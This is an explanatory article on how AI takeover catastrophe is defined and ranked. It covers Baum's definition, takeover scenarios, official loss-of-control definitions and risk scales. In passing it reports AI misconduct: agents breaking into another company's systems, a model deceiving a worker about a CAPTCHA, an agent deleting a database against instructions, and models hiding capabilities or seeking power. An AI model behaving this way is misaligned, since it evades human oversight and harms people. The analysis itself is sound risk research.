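# AI takeover catastrophe: how it is defined and how it is ranked against other AI harms

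## What separates an AI takeover from other AI harms

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of the world, so that humanity's future depends mainly on what they do. An AI takeover catastrophe is a takeover that leads to mass death, human extinction or severe and lasting harm to humanity. The risk researcher Seth Baum's definition has the same two parts, a takeover and a catastrophe. No AI takeover has happened, but many AI safety researchers rank a takeover catastrophe above every other danger from AI. Others want at least as much effort to go toward different catastrophes or toward harms that people suffer now.

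Four examples illustrate the difference between an AI takeover and other AI harms. AI systems that run factories, networks and weapons stop obeying people, nobody can shut them down, and humanity dies out. A terrorist with little training in biology makes a pathogen by following an AI system's advice, and millions die. A dictator uses AI to watch every citizen and to replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused orders, and the regime never falls. A chatbot agrees with the delusions of a mentally ill user, who gets worse.

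All four are grave, but only the takeover ends with no human in charge. The terrorist and the dictator deliberately use AI as a tool, whereas nobody intends the harm from the chatbot. A harm that kills more people is also not necessarily more permanent. The pathogen could kill millions and the world could still rebuild within decades, while the dictatorship might kill relatively few people and last forever.

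The idea of an AI takeover predates the technology. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, since design is itself such a task, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question of control in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system far more capable than people could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, and that taking power would serve almost any aim it had.

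### Causes and outcomes

Some terms describe how a harm begins. *Misalignment* is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a more serious case in mid-2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised what its agents had done only afterwards.

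Neither case came near a takeover. Bengio and colleagues hold that, to actually escape human control, AI systems would need the capability to undermine it, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. A system could meet these conditions without hating humanity. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system might seek power simply because resources and freedom from interference help with most goals.

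*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. It can overlap with misalignment, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control. If the system succeeded, the misuse would also be a takeover, because whether an event is a takeover depends on who holds control afterwards, regardless of who started it.

Other terms describe outcomes. *Disempowerment* means that humanity loses its power to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. A *global catastrophe* is severe harm across the world from which humanity might still recover. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become, so it can happen even if people survive. This last definition follows Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

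### Why takeover and extinction are different things

"Extinction", "takeover" and "existential catastrophe" overlap but mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be extinction without a takeover. AI systems might also take all power and leave people alive, which would be a takeover without extinction. A permanent human dictatorship would be neither, but it would still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, which covers four classes of outcome: humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach an advanced stage in a form that is beyond repair, or reach a good one and later ruin it.

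By "humanity," Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he does not want to call it a disaster if our descendants change themselves into another species. Read literally, this definition can include AI systems. A takeover that killed every person would then be an existential catastrophe only if what the AI systems went on to build was much worse than what could have been. Most people would call the takeover a catastrophe without making that comparison, and the term "AI takeover catastrophe" does not require it.

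Official definitions of existential risk are sometimes narrower. A U.S. law enacted in 2022 limits "existential risk" to the potential for human extinction and classes events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide as "global catastrophic risk". A takeover that left eight billion people alive could therefore be an existential risk by Bostrom's definition but only a global catastrophic risk under U.S. law. People who agree on the facts of such a scenario may still misunderstand each other if they use different definitions.

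In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, Ryan Greenblatt considers how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. He thinks most of the danger to people would then come from industrial growth, because machines that expanded without limit would boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for material, killing people as a by-product.

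However, Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a year and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. He thinks such a preference is about 85% likely to exist and about 80% likely to suffice if it does, which gives roughly a 70% chance that it protects people from this danger.

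After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds a few percentage points for AI systems that specifically aim to kill people and a few more for killing during the takeover itself, which brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half of everyone alive. He also counts people as dead if the AI systems alter them against their will until they are effectively someone else.

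Greenblatt was partly arguing against the view that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. One reader replied that the chance of the AI systems caring even slightly about people was at most 10 to 15%, partly because training good enough to instil real concern would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a strong objection to one of Greenblatt's reasons. It is a weaker objection to his other suggestion, that the AI systems might spare people as part of a bargain with another powerful party, though that is also the most speculative part of his case. The figures are best read as showing that takeover and extinction need separate estimates.

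In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and ask for a separate argument for each. People live in scattered places and varied conditions, so an account of how AI could cause a terrible disaster still has to explain why nobody would survive it or rebuild.

### A map of the other harms

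Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, which serve as a rough map of what lies around a takeover.

- **Malicious use**, their label for misuse, covers fraud and fake intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The terrorist's pathogen belongs here. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.
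- **Malfunctions** are failures of a system to work as its developer or user intended. They range from invented facts and faulty code to *loss of control*, the official term for AI systems operating outside human control. A takeover belongs here.
- **Systemic risks** come from the spread of AI through society. The group includes effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and the chatbot that worsens a mental illness falls under autonomy.

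The groups are based on cause and indicate little about a harm's size, so a false citation and human extinction can both be malfunctions. The dictator doesn't fit neatly into any group. His case is closest to malicious use, but there is no separate heading for an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate power. Loss of control falls under two groups, because people could also give up control passively by relying on AI for more and more decisions, and the *Report* covers part of that danger under autonomy. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered. It narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission of these *present harms*, which people already suffer, doesn't mean they are less important.

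### Five questions for any AI catastrophe

Cause alone does little to distinguish an AI takeover from other AI harms, so it helps to describe each scenario along several dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this, then traces the steps that lead to harm. Five questions are enough to tell most cases apart: who ends up in control, what happens to people, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it happens, and how severe it must be to count.

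| Example | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control and humanity dies out | The AI systems | Everyone dies | No | Days to decades | As an AI takeover catastrophe and an existential catastrophe |
| A terrorist makes a pathogen with AI | Human governments, if they survive | Up to billions die | Usually, if enough people survive | Months to years | As a global catastrophe if it spreads worldwide; as existential only if recovery fails |
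| A dictator rules permanently with AI | One person or a small group | Most live without freedom | No | A sudden coup or slow consolidation | As existential for Bostrom, but not in the U.S. Code |
| A chatbot worsens a user's illness | Nobody new | One person and those close to them suffer | Often, with treatment; never after a death | Weeks to months | As a present harm |

Reversibility is the hardest criterion to judge, because people living through a disaster don't know how it will end. Suppose a world dictatorship looks permanent but collapses after three centuries. In hindsight it was not an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent, but reasonable observers would have called it one until it collapsed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether the definition should depend on the actual outcome or on the odds at the time, and philosophers have not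 settled the question. For an AI takeover, a definition based on the odds seems more useful, because people have to decide what to do beforehand.

Speed matters because a sudden seizure of power leaves people little time to respond. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles. They have plenty of time to respond, but there may be no obvious moment to act. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count handing decisions to AI as disempowerment so long as people keep a realistic way to take them back.

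### What it means to rank a risk

Whether AI takeover should take priority over other AI harms depends on how probable each harm is, how severe it would be, how much extra effort would help, and how much effort it already gets.

The probability of an AI takeover is uncertain, and so is AI's causal role in present harms. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They found experts split between those who think extinction is plausible and those who think the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem. Among present harms, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, but there is no clear evidence of how many of them the chatbot made worse.

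Severity depends heavily on whether future people count. Bostrom cites a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second removes every later generation. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

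The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Bostrom acknowledges that these assumptions are simplifications. Someone who rejects them can still think extinction terrible without letting it outweigh everything else. Even accepting them doesn't justify ranking takeover first, because the same 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake in an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. The calculation supports ranking existential catastrophes above other harms, but it gives no way to rank them against each other.

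The choice of measure also changes which facts matter. Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover would cause extinction 10% or 90% of the time, because humanity loses its future either way. But the difference matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

The remaining two criteria can overturn a ranking by size. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, an engineered pandemic has a 2% chance, and either would kill everyone. If another billion dollars would lower the takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points and the pandemic risk by 0.5, the money should go to preventing the pandemic, even though the takeover is five times as likely. Existing effort matters because the cheapest improvements tend to be made first, so later spending achieves less per dollar. But low spending alone is weak evidence that more money would do much good,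 because a problem may also attract little money when nobody knows how to spend it well.

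## Seth Baum's two-part definition of AI takeover catastrophe

For decades, people who worried about an AI takeover were worrying about machines that nobody had built. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, were arguably the first real ones to raise the fear. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, examined whether those models could take over the world. He directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and his paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* defines an AI takeover catastrophe as an event with two properties:

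- (A) One or more AI systems take control of the world. What happens to humanity then depends mainly on how the systems behave, and people can neither shut them down nor decide their own fate.
- (B) The systems use that control in a way that results in catastrophe.

AI systems might gain control by hacking into infrastructure, manipulating people over the internet, using robots, or some means nobody has imagined. Someone could design them to cause a catastrophe once they had control, but few people want that, so Baum thinks a catastrophe could more easily be a by-product of another goal. For example, a system built to maximise economic production might automate the whole economy and leave people to starve.

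Baum counts an outcome as catastrophic if it greatly reduces the amount of moral value in the world. Mass death, extinction, a worldwide collapse in living conditions and large-scale suffering would all qualify. He sets no numerical threshold, and the differences between global and existential catastrophes don't matter for his purposes.

Most of the paper concerns A. Baum treats B as secondary because what AI systems would do with control matters only if they can get it, and because even a harmless takeover would be a momentous event. This priority suits a study of models that probably can't take over, since what they would do with control then doesn't matter. It is less suitable for more capable systems, because if they could take over, safety would depend mostly on their goals.

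In a takeover without catastrophe, AI systems would run the world and nobody could overrule them, but people would live about as well as before, or better. This would satisfy A but not B. Baum uses "takeover without catastrophe" a little differently, for a model that has the ability to take over but no notion of doing so, though strictly speaking such a model would not have taken over.

### Two routes to takeover

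Earlier writers focused on two kinds of scenario. In a rapid takeover, which Bostrom emphasised in *Superintelligence*, a single system quickly becomes far more capable, perhaps by improving its own code or seizing computing power. It then defeats the people trying to stop it and suppresses any rival AI. In a gradual takeover, which Baum traces to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, people hand more and more of the economy to a network of AI systems because it is profitable. Eventually the network can run without people, who can no longer provide for themselves.

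Baum gives an example of each using language models, which learn to identify the *token* (a word or piece of text) that best fits the text they have received. In his rapid example, an advanced model tries to do this better by acquiring more resources, and it turns the world into a giant factory for token calculations, killing everyone as a side effect.

In his example of a gradual takeover, companies use language models to automate jobs, then to manage the computers that control industry, infrastructure and the military. Profits rise and the economy grows. After a while, people can't remove the models without causing major breakdowns and suffering. Human oversight lapses, the models behave more and more erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to survive.

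| Question | Rapid takeover by one system | Gradual takeover by many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control? | One AI system | A network of AI systems |
| What happens to people? | Everyone dies | They lose what they need to survive |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Probably not | Probably not, once people depend on the network |
| How fast? | Quickly, with no stated timescale | Step by step, with no stated timescale |
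| Does it count? | Yes, by causing a large loss of moral value | Yes, for the same reason |

He offers both as illustrations, not predictions, and admits they may seem fanciful. The token factory is less convincing, because it assumes that a model trained to identify tokens would want to identify as many as possible, or as accurately as possible, for ever. Training doesn't reliably produce the goal it rewards. The agent that went to the coin's old position had learned something other than "collect the coin", and a language model might likewise learn goals that have little to do with tokens. The gradual example assumes only that companies keep automating because it makes money.

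### Seven characteristics and a formula

Baum avoids milestones such as "superintelligence" because he is interested in whether a system could take over, however intelligent it is. He collects seven relevant characteristics from earlier research and describes them only in general terms, partly so that the paper can't serve as a guide to building a dangerous system.

1. *Intelligence amplification*: the system can make itself more capable, for example by obtaining computing power, copying itself or changing its code. Each improvement may make the next one easier.
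2. *Strategizing*: it can plan for distant goals in a complex world, against intelligent opponents.
3. *Social manipulation*: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception or threats.
4. *Hacking*: it can find and exploit security flaws despite human opposition.
5. *Technology research*: it can develop new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, to use against people.
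6. *Economic productivity*: it can earn money to buy resources, or automate so much work that people are no longer necessary.
7. *Dangerous goals*: it has goals that would lead it both to take over and to cause a catastrophe, whether or not catastrophe is the aim.

The first six come from Bostrom's list for a rapid takeover by one system. They fit a gradual takeover less closely, since a network that people willingly put in charge of the economy may have little need to hack anything. Baum warns that the seven may be neither necessary nor sufficient, though he finds it hard to imagine a takeover without strategizing and notes that several other accounts also rely on social manipulation.

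He then combines the characteristics in a formula:

*R* = *P*<sub>T</sub> × *P*<sub>K</sub>

*R* is the risk that a particular AI system, or group of systems, causes a takeover catastrophe. *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that it can take over, which depends on the six abilities. *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability that it causes a takeover catastrophe if it can take over, which depends on its goals. Baum doesn't put numbers into the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, the introduction to the journal's special issue by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, calls it a "stylized model".

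For example, if a hypothetical system has a 10% chance of being able to take over, and a 40% chance of causing a takeover catastrophe if it is able to, then *R* is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%.

The 40% combines the chance that a system able to take over would do so with the chance that the takeover would be catastrophic. If these chances are 50% and 80%, the chance of a takeover is 5%, made up of a 4% chance of a catastrophic one and a 1% chance of a harmless one. If they are 40% and 100%, the chance of a takeover is 4%, and any takeover would be catastrophic. *R* is 4% in both cases because it leaves out harmless takeovers, although Baum thinks a harmless takeover would matter a great deal.

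A more serious difficulty is that the two terms depend on each other. A language model that only recognises patterns in text, without understanding the world, might never develop dangerous goals such as seizing resources, but Baum points out that it probably couldn't take over either. A model that did understand the world might have both the ability and the goals.

In another example with invented numbers, ten of 100 possible future models understand the world. Five of those ten could take over, and four of those five have dangerous goals. Four of the five that understand the world but couldn't take over also have dangerous goals. The other 90 models have neither the ability nor the goals. Someone who estimated the terms separately would find that 5% of models could take over and 8% have dangerous goals, and would multiply these to get 0.4%. The true figure is 4%, because four of the five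 models able to take over have dangerous goals. The formula gives the right answer only if *P*<sub>K</sub> is estimated just for systems able to take over.

The formula also does not specify how the six abilities combine. They can reinforce one another, as when a system tricks an employee into revealing a password or spends its profits on research. The formula has no separate term for human defences, although the same hacking skill achieves less against well-protected computers. *R* also applies to individual systems, so twenty systems that each carried an independent 1% risk would together carry a risk of about 18%.

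### The verdict in 2024

Baum compared the seven characteristics with published evidence on the language models of the time. He found some sign of each of the six abilities, but large gaps between what the models could do and what a takeover might require.

Strategizing was the models' greatest weakness. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4, then among the most capable models, for sentences that still made sense with their words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". It gave "We need both to survive", which reversed is "Survive to both need we". A system could fail at word puzzles and still plan well elsewhere, so this test is weak evidence about whether it could take over the world, but models also did badly on other planning tasks. Some models also produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Baum was reluctant to treat this as evidence of real plans, because the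 models might have been repeating patterns from their training data.

The evidence on intelligence amplification came from narrow fields. One group had language models write a million programming problems with solutions, then trained the models on them to improve their coding. But human researchers and heavy spending on computing power still drove progress at the frontier. In hacking and technology research, models served mainly as tools for people. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it generated false scientific claims.

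The models were better at social manipulation. GPT-4 reportedly persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. In a game in which one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at avoiding detection. The models also showed economic promise, though they invented facts and their developers were losing money.

Baum concluded that these models had a low, perhaps very low, chance of being able to take over. He didn't rule it out, because researchers might have missed an ability, the list of characteristics might be wrong, or models might be hiding what they could do. He saw a case for focusing governance of existing models on other problems, such as misinformation, bias and the exploitation of low-paid workers.

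Baum was less sure about future models. Experts disagreed about whether deep learning, the technique behind language models, could ever produce every kind of intelligence. He thought its limits looked fundamental and the risk would probably stay low, but models had already surprised their developers. He also thought a language model might be more dangerous as part of a larger system. Researchers had already combined one with planning software to play the strategy game Diplomacy, which compensated for the weakness he considered most important.

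Baum's verdict is now out of date. He found that language models would need further abilities to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September Christiano, whose work the gradual scenario draws on, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning did not measure what AI systems can do, and the break-in was far from a takeover. But the 2024 paper relied on tests of much weaker systems, so it is poor evidence that current ones are safe.

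### Warning signs and the cost of a moratorium

The paper's advice has held up better than its conclusion. Baum recommended watching for increases in the capabilities a takeover might need, for certain milestones in deep learning, and for attempts by AI systems to acquire power. If such signs appeared, governments and developers could tighten the rules, and might halt research and development until they had dealt with the danger. They would have to act before a takeover, because it could leave nobody able to govern AI.

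Others have since taken up the idea of monitoring. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes a takeover by AI systems in different roles and tracks over time the capabilities it would require. But a list of capabilities doesn't establish how large a change should trigger action, and Baum doesn't specify this either. Any plan that depends on noticing capabilities is also weaker because models may hide them.

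Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change course, and that it could come years before AI systems visibly rule. For example, if a developer has contained a dangerous system, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and competitors are about to build and release their own, it may already be too late even though no AI controls anything yet. A warning sign is useful only if it appears before that point, so the triggers need to be set early, when the evidence is still weak.

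Early action to reduce the risk of takeover could increase other catastrophic risks. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers any system more advanced than GPT-4 an unacceptable takeover risk, proposed a worldwide moratorium on new language models. He wanted states to enforce it by military means, including air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Baum objected that the United States and China both have major AI developers and nuclear weapons, so enforcing the moratorium could raise the risk of nuclear war.

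Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the takeover risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moratorium would halve the takeover risk but add one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. If the takeover risk is 0.1%, the moratorium removes only 0.05 points and does not look worthwhile. If it is 10%, the moratorium removes five points and might be justified, especially since humanity could probably recover from a nuclear war more easily than from a takeover. Baum found the trade-off hard to resolve and based his objection largely on the weakness of existing models. His objection therefore applies to a militarily enforced moratorium in 2024, and it is weaker if the takeover risk has since grown. He preferred measures that help with several problems at once, such as stronger institutions for governing AI in governments and companies.

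### What counts as control of the world?

Because A allows for "one or more" AI systems, it doesn't require a single controller. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that many controllers might become one anyway. Software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so a system with a small lead could spread across the available hardware, improve itself and pull further ahead. But the paper also predicts that a lasting balance between rival AI systems would leave humans with little power and few resources.

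In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales is more hopeful about rivalry between AI systems. If several were competing, people might ally with some against others. AI systems could then hold most of the world's power while people kept enough leverage to affect the outcome, and A would be false. The number of controllers matters mainly because it affects how much leverage people keep.

"Control" can also mean different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines it in terms of setting and achieving goals. By that definition, nobody may be in control at the end of Baum's gradual example, because the models are behaving erratically and may not be achieving any goal. Yet people's survival depends entirely on what the models do. A should cover this case, since starving people are no better off if the models have no plan. The most important part of A is that humanity's fate depends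 on AI systems, whether or not those systems are pursuing anything together.

Bier and colleagues describe takeover as AI taking over "key decisions", but this test is too weak because AI systems could make many such decisions while people kept the power to overrule them. Requiring that AI be physically impossible to switch off would be too strict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy so dependent on AI that switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods. If people could stop the AI only by starving themselves, they would have very little control, even with a working off switch.

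Bales also considers a future in which humans keep Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would have no say over most of what happened in the galaxy, but it could still govern itself. Whether A holds depends on why the AI systems leave Earth alone. If human weapons deter them, people still control their own fate. If the AI systems could take Earth at any time but choose not to, people live well only because the AI systems allow it. That is arguably already a takeover, and a good example of one without a catastrophe.

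How AI systems gain power matters in some definitions of takeover but not in part A of Baum's. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt excludes cases in which AI systems acquire power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Baum's gradual takeover begins with this kind of willing exchange, so Greenblatt might not count it as a takeover.

### How much harm makes it a catastrophe?

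Forecasters need a more precise version of B than "a large decline in moral value". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June, counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

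Most of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. None of these figures is an estimate of *R*, because neither kind of event requires a takeover. Forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

A count of deaths is easy to check, but it would miss some takeovers that most people would call catastrophic. Greenblatt suggests that AI systems with only a slight preference for human survival might keep people alive in a shelter while boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere. If few people died, this would fall below the survey's threshold, but Baum would clearly count it as a collapse in living conditions. Deaths spread over several decades could also fall below the threshold.

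Baum's broader standard handles these cases better, but it relies on a theory of what has moral value. If AI systems can have good lives, someone might argue that billions of happy AI systems make up for the loss of humanity, so total value in the world has not fallen. Defining the catastrophe as severe harm to humanity avoids that argument.

The definition doesn't settle whether losing control is itself a severe harm. Someone who values self-government highly might call any permanent takeover a catastrophe, however comfortable people are afterwards, while someone who cares only about welfare would disagree. Bales leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. If losing control were always enough, A would guarantee B and the definition would not need two parts. Keeping the parts separate means that B must require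 some harm beyond the loss of control.

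## Official definitions: the EU code, the International AI Safety Report and California law

Governments rarely write about "AI takeover". Their documents refer to *loss of control*, which is close to the first half of Baum's definition, or to *catastrophic risk*, which is closer to the second. The wording affects what companies must test for and report. On a literal reading of one official definition, people already lose control of AI systems from time to time, but under another, no system on the market is close to causing a loss of control.

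### How hard must it be to regain control?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, defines loss of control as the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions would qualify even if its developer could switch it off at any moment.

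The *International AI Safety Report* has a stricter definition. In its 2025 edition, loss of control meant that AI systems were operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions using a real accident in which a coding agent wiped a service's entire live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The accident arguably meets the EU definition because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent, but it doesn't meet the *Report*'s because regaining control was simple.

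Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU drafters meant to include such accidents. The code treats loss of control as a *systemic risk*, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The loss of one database meets neither condition. The code's rules of interpretation support their view, because under them readers should resolve doubts in light of how probable and severe the harm is. The accident could still be evidence of a systemic risk, since an agent that tends to ignore instructions could do a lot of damage if a hundred thousand businesses used it.

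The 2026 edition of the *Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, who also helped write that edition, had pointed out in the Apollo study that the older phrase left it unclear whether a very costly recovery counted.

For example, suppose the AI systems that run a country's hospitals and ports stop obeying people. People know that cutting power to the data centres would stop the systems, but it would also shut the hospitals. The case arguably falls outside the 2025 definition because there is a clear path to regaining control, but it meets the 2026 definition because that path would be extremely costly.

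Neither definition requires AI systems to control the world. A system that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control under both, even if it had little power over people. Loss of control is therefore a broader category than takeover, and evidence that loss of control could happen is only partial evidence that a takeover could happen.

### Active and passive loss of control

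Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. *Passive* loss of control comes from over-reliance on AI and does not require any system to resist. In the hospital example, the loss of control is active if the systems resist correction and passive if they make decisions that nobody understands well enough to overrule.

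Some researchers use "loss of control" more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes everything from a system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to gradual disempowerment.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" more narrowly in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They start from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's account of control and say that control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They exclude passive cases, systems that someone deliberately designs to escape, and systems that are merely unpredictable. That leaves systems that resist correction because survival and resources help with almost any goal.

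Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could make such a system dangerous, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave this grade largely because the experiments were too artificial to show what would happen in ordinary use. The models in the studies also dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The review leaves out passive loss of control, so its grade doesn't cover every way people could lose control.

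### The EU code's four named risks

Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks and look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The four are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**: a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to build or more destructive.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.
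- **Cyber offence**: a model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Takeover has no separate entry, though loss of control covers the most obvious route to it. The dictator and the chatbot from the opening examples fall outside the four entries, under a longer list that developers must draw on when they look for other risks. Its examples include concentration of power, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security.

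Developers have more discretion over these. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Many present harms could fail the first condition, since a biased hiring system doesn't need an advanced model. The code's drafters expected its systemic-risk rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If the code omits a harm, that means the drafters chose not to make those companies always check for it, which is weak evidence about how much the harm matters.

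Under the EU code, irreversibility is one of several characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, along with speed and the possibility that one failure sets off others. A risk can be systemic without being irreversible.

The definition also concerns control of "a model", so it fits poorly with a gradual takeover by many systems. Each company might still be able to modify or shut down its own model, while society could no longer manage without the network of models. Each model would then count as under control, even though people had lost control of their future.

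### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that officials could act on, so they looked at what researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that reasonably fitted at least one of four official definitions. This left 40 loss-of-control scenarios.

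Only 12 had outcomes concrete enough for the researchers to estimate their cost. Four ended in human extinction. The other eight were two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

The filter was broad because a scenario needed to fit only one of the four definitions. One of them, from a U.S. Senate bill, covers any AI system that deviates from rules set by its designers or operators. A scenario could therefore be among the 40 without meeting the *Report*'s definition of loss of control.

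From the 12 scenarios, Stix and colleagues derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The database deletion is an example.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain. All eight of the scenarios that stop short of extinction belong here.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

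They don't count deviation as loss of control, because none of the 12 scenarios was that mild. The scenarios are reasonable evidence of how researchers use the term, but 12 is a small sample, and people who write about loss of control have little reason to describe minor accidents.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 U.S. government assessment of national threats. It counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. For several other hazards, such as floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million. Using the lower threshold would not change the category of any of the 12 scenarios, since even the least costly one caused about $30 billion in losses, but it might change the category of a real accident.

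### How the scale works

Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by *severity* (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic cost to measure both, and converted it to a score:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion, the top of the range, scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, because log<sub>10</sub>(1.4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) is about 9.15, log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) is about 14.74, and 9.15 / 14.74 × 100 is about 62.

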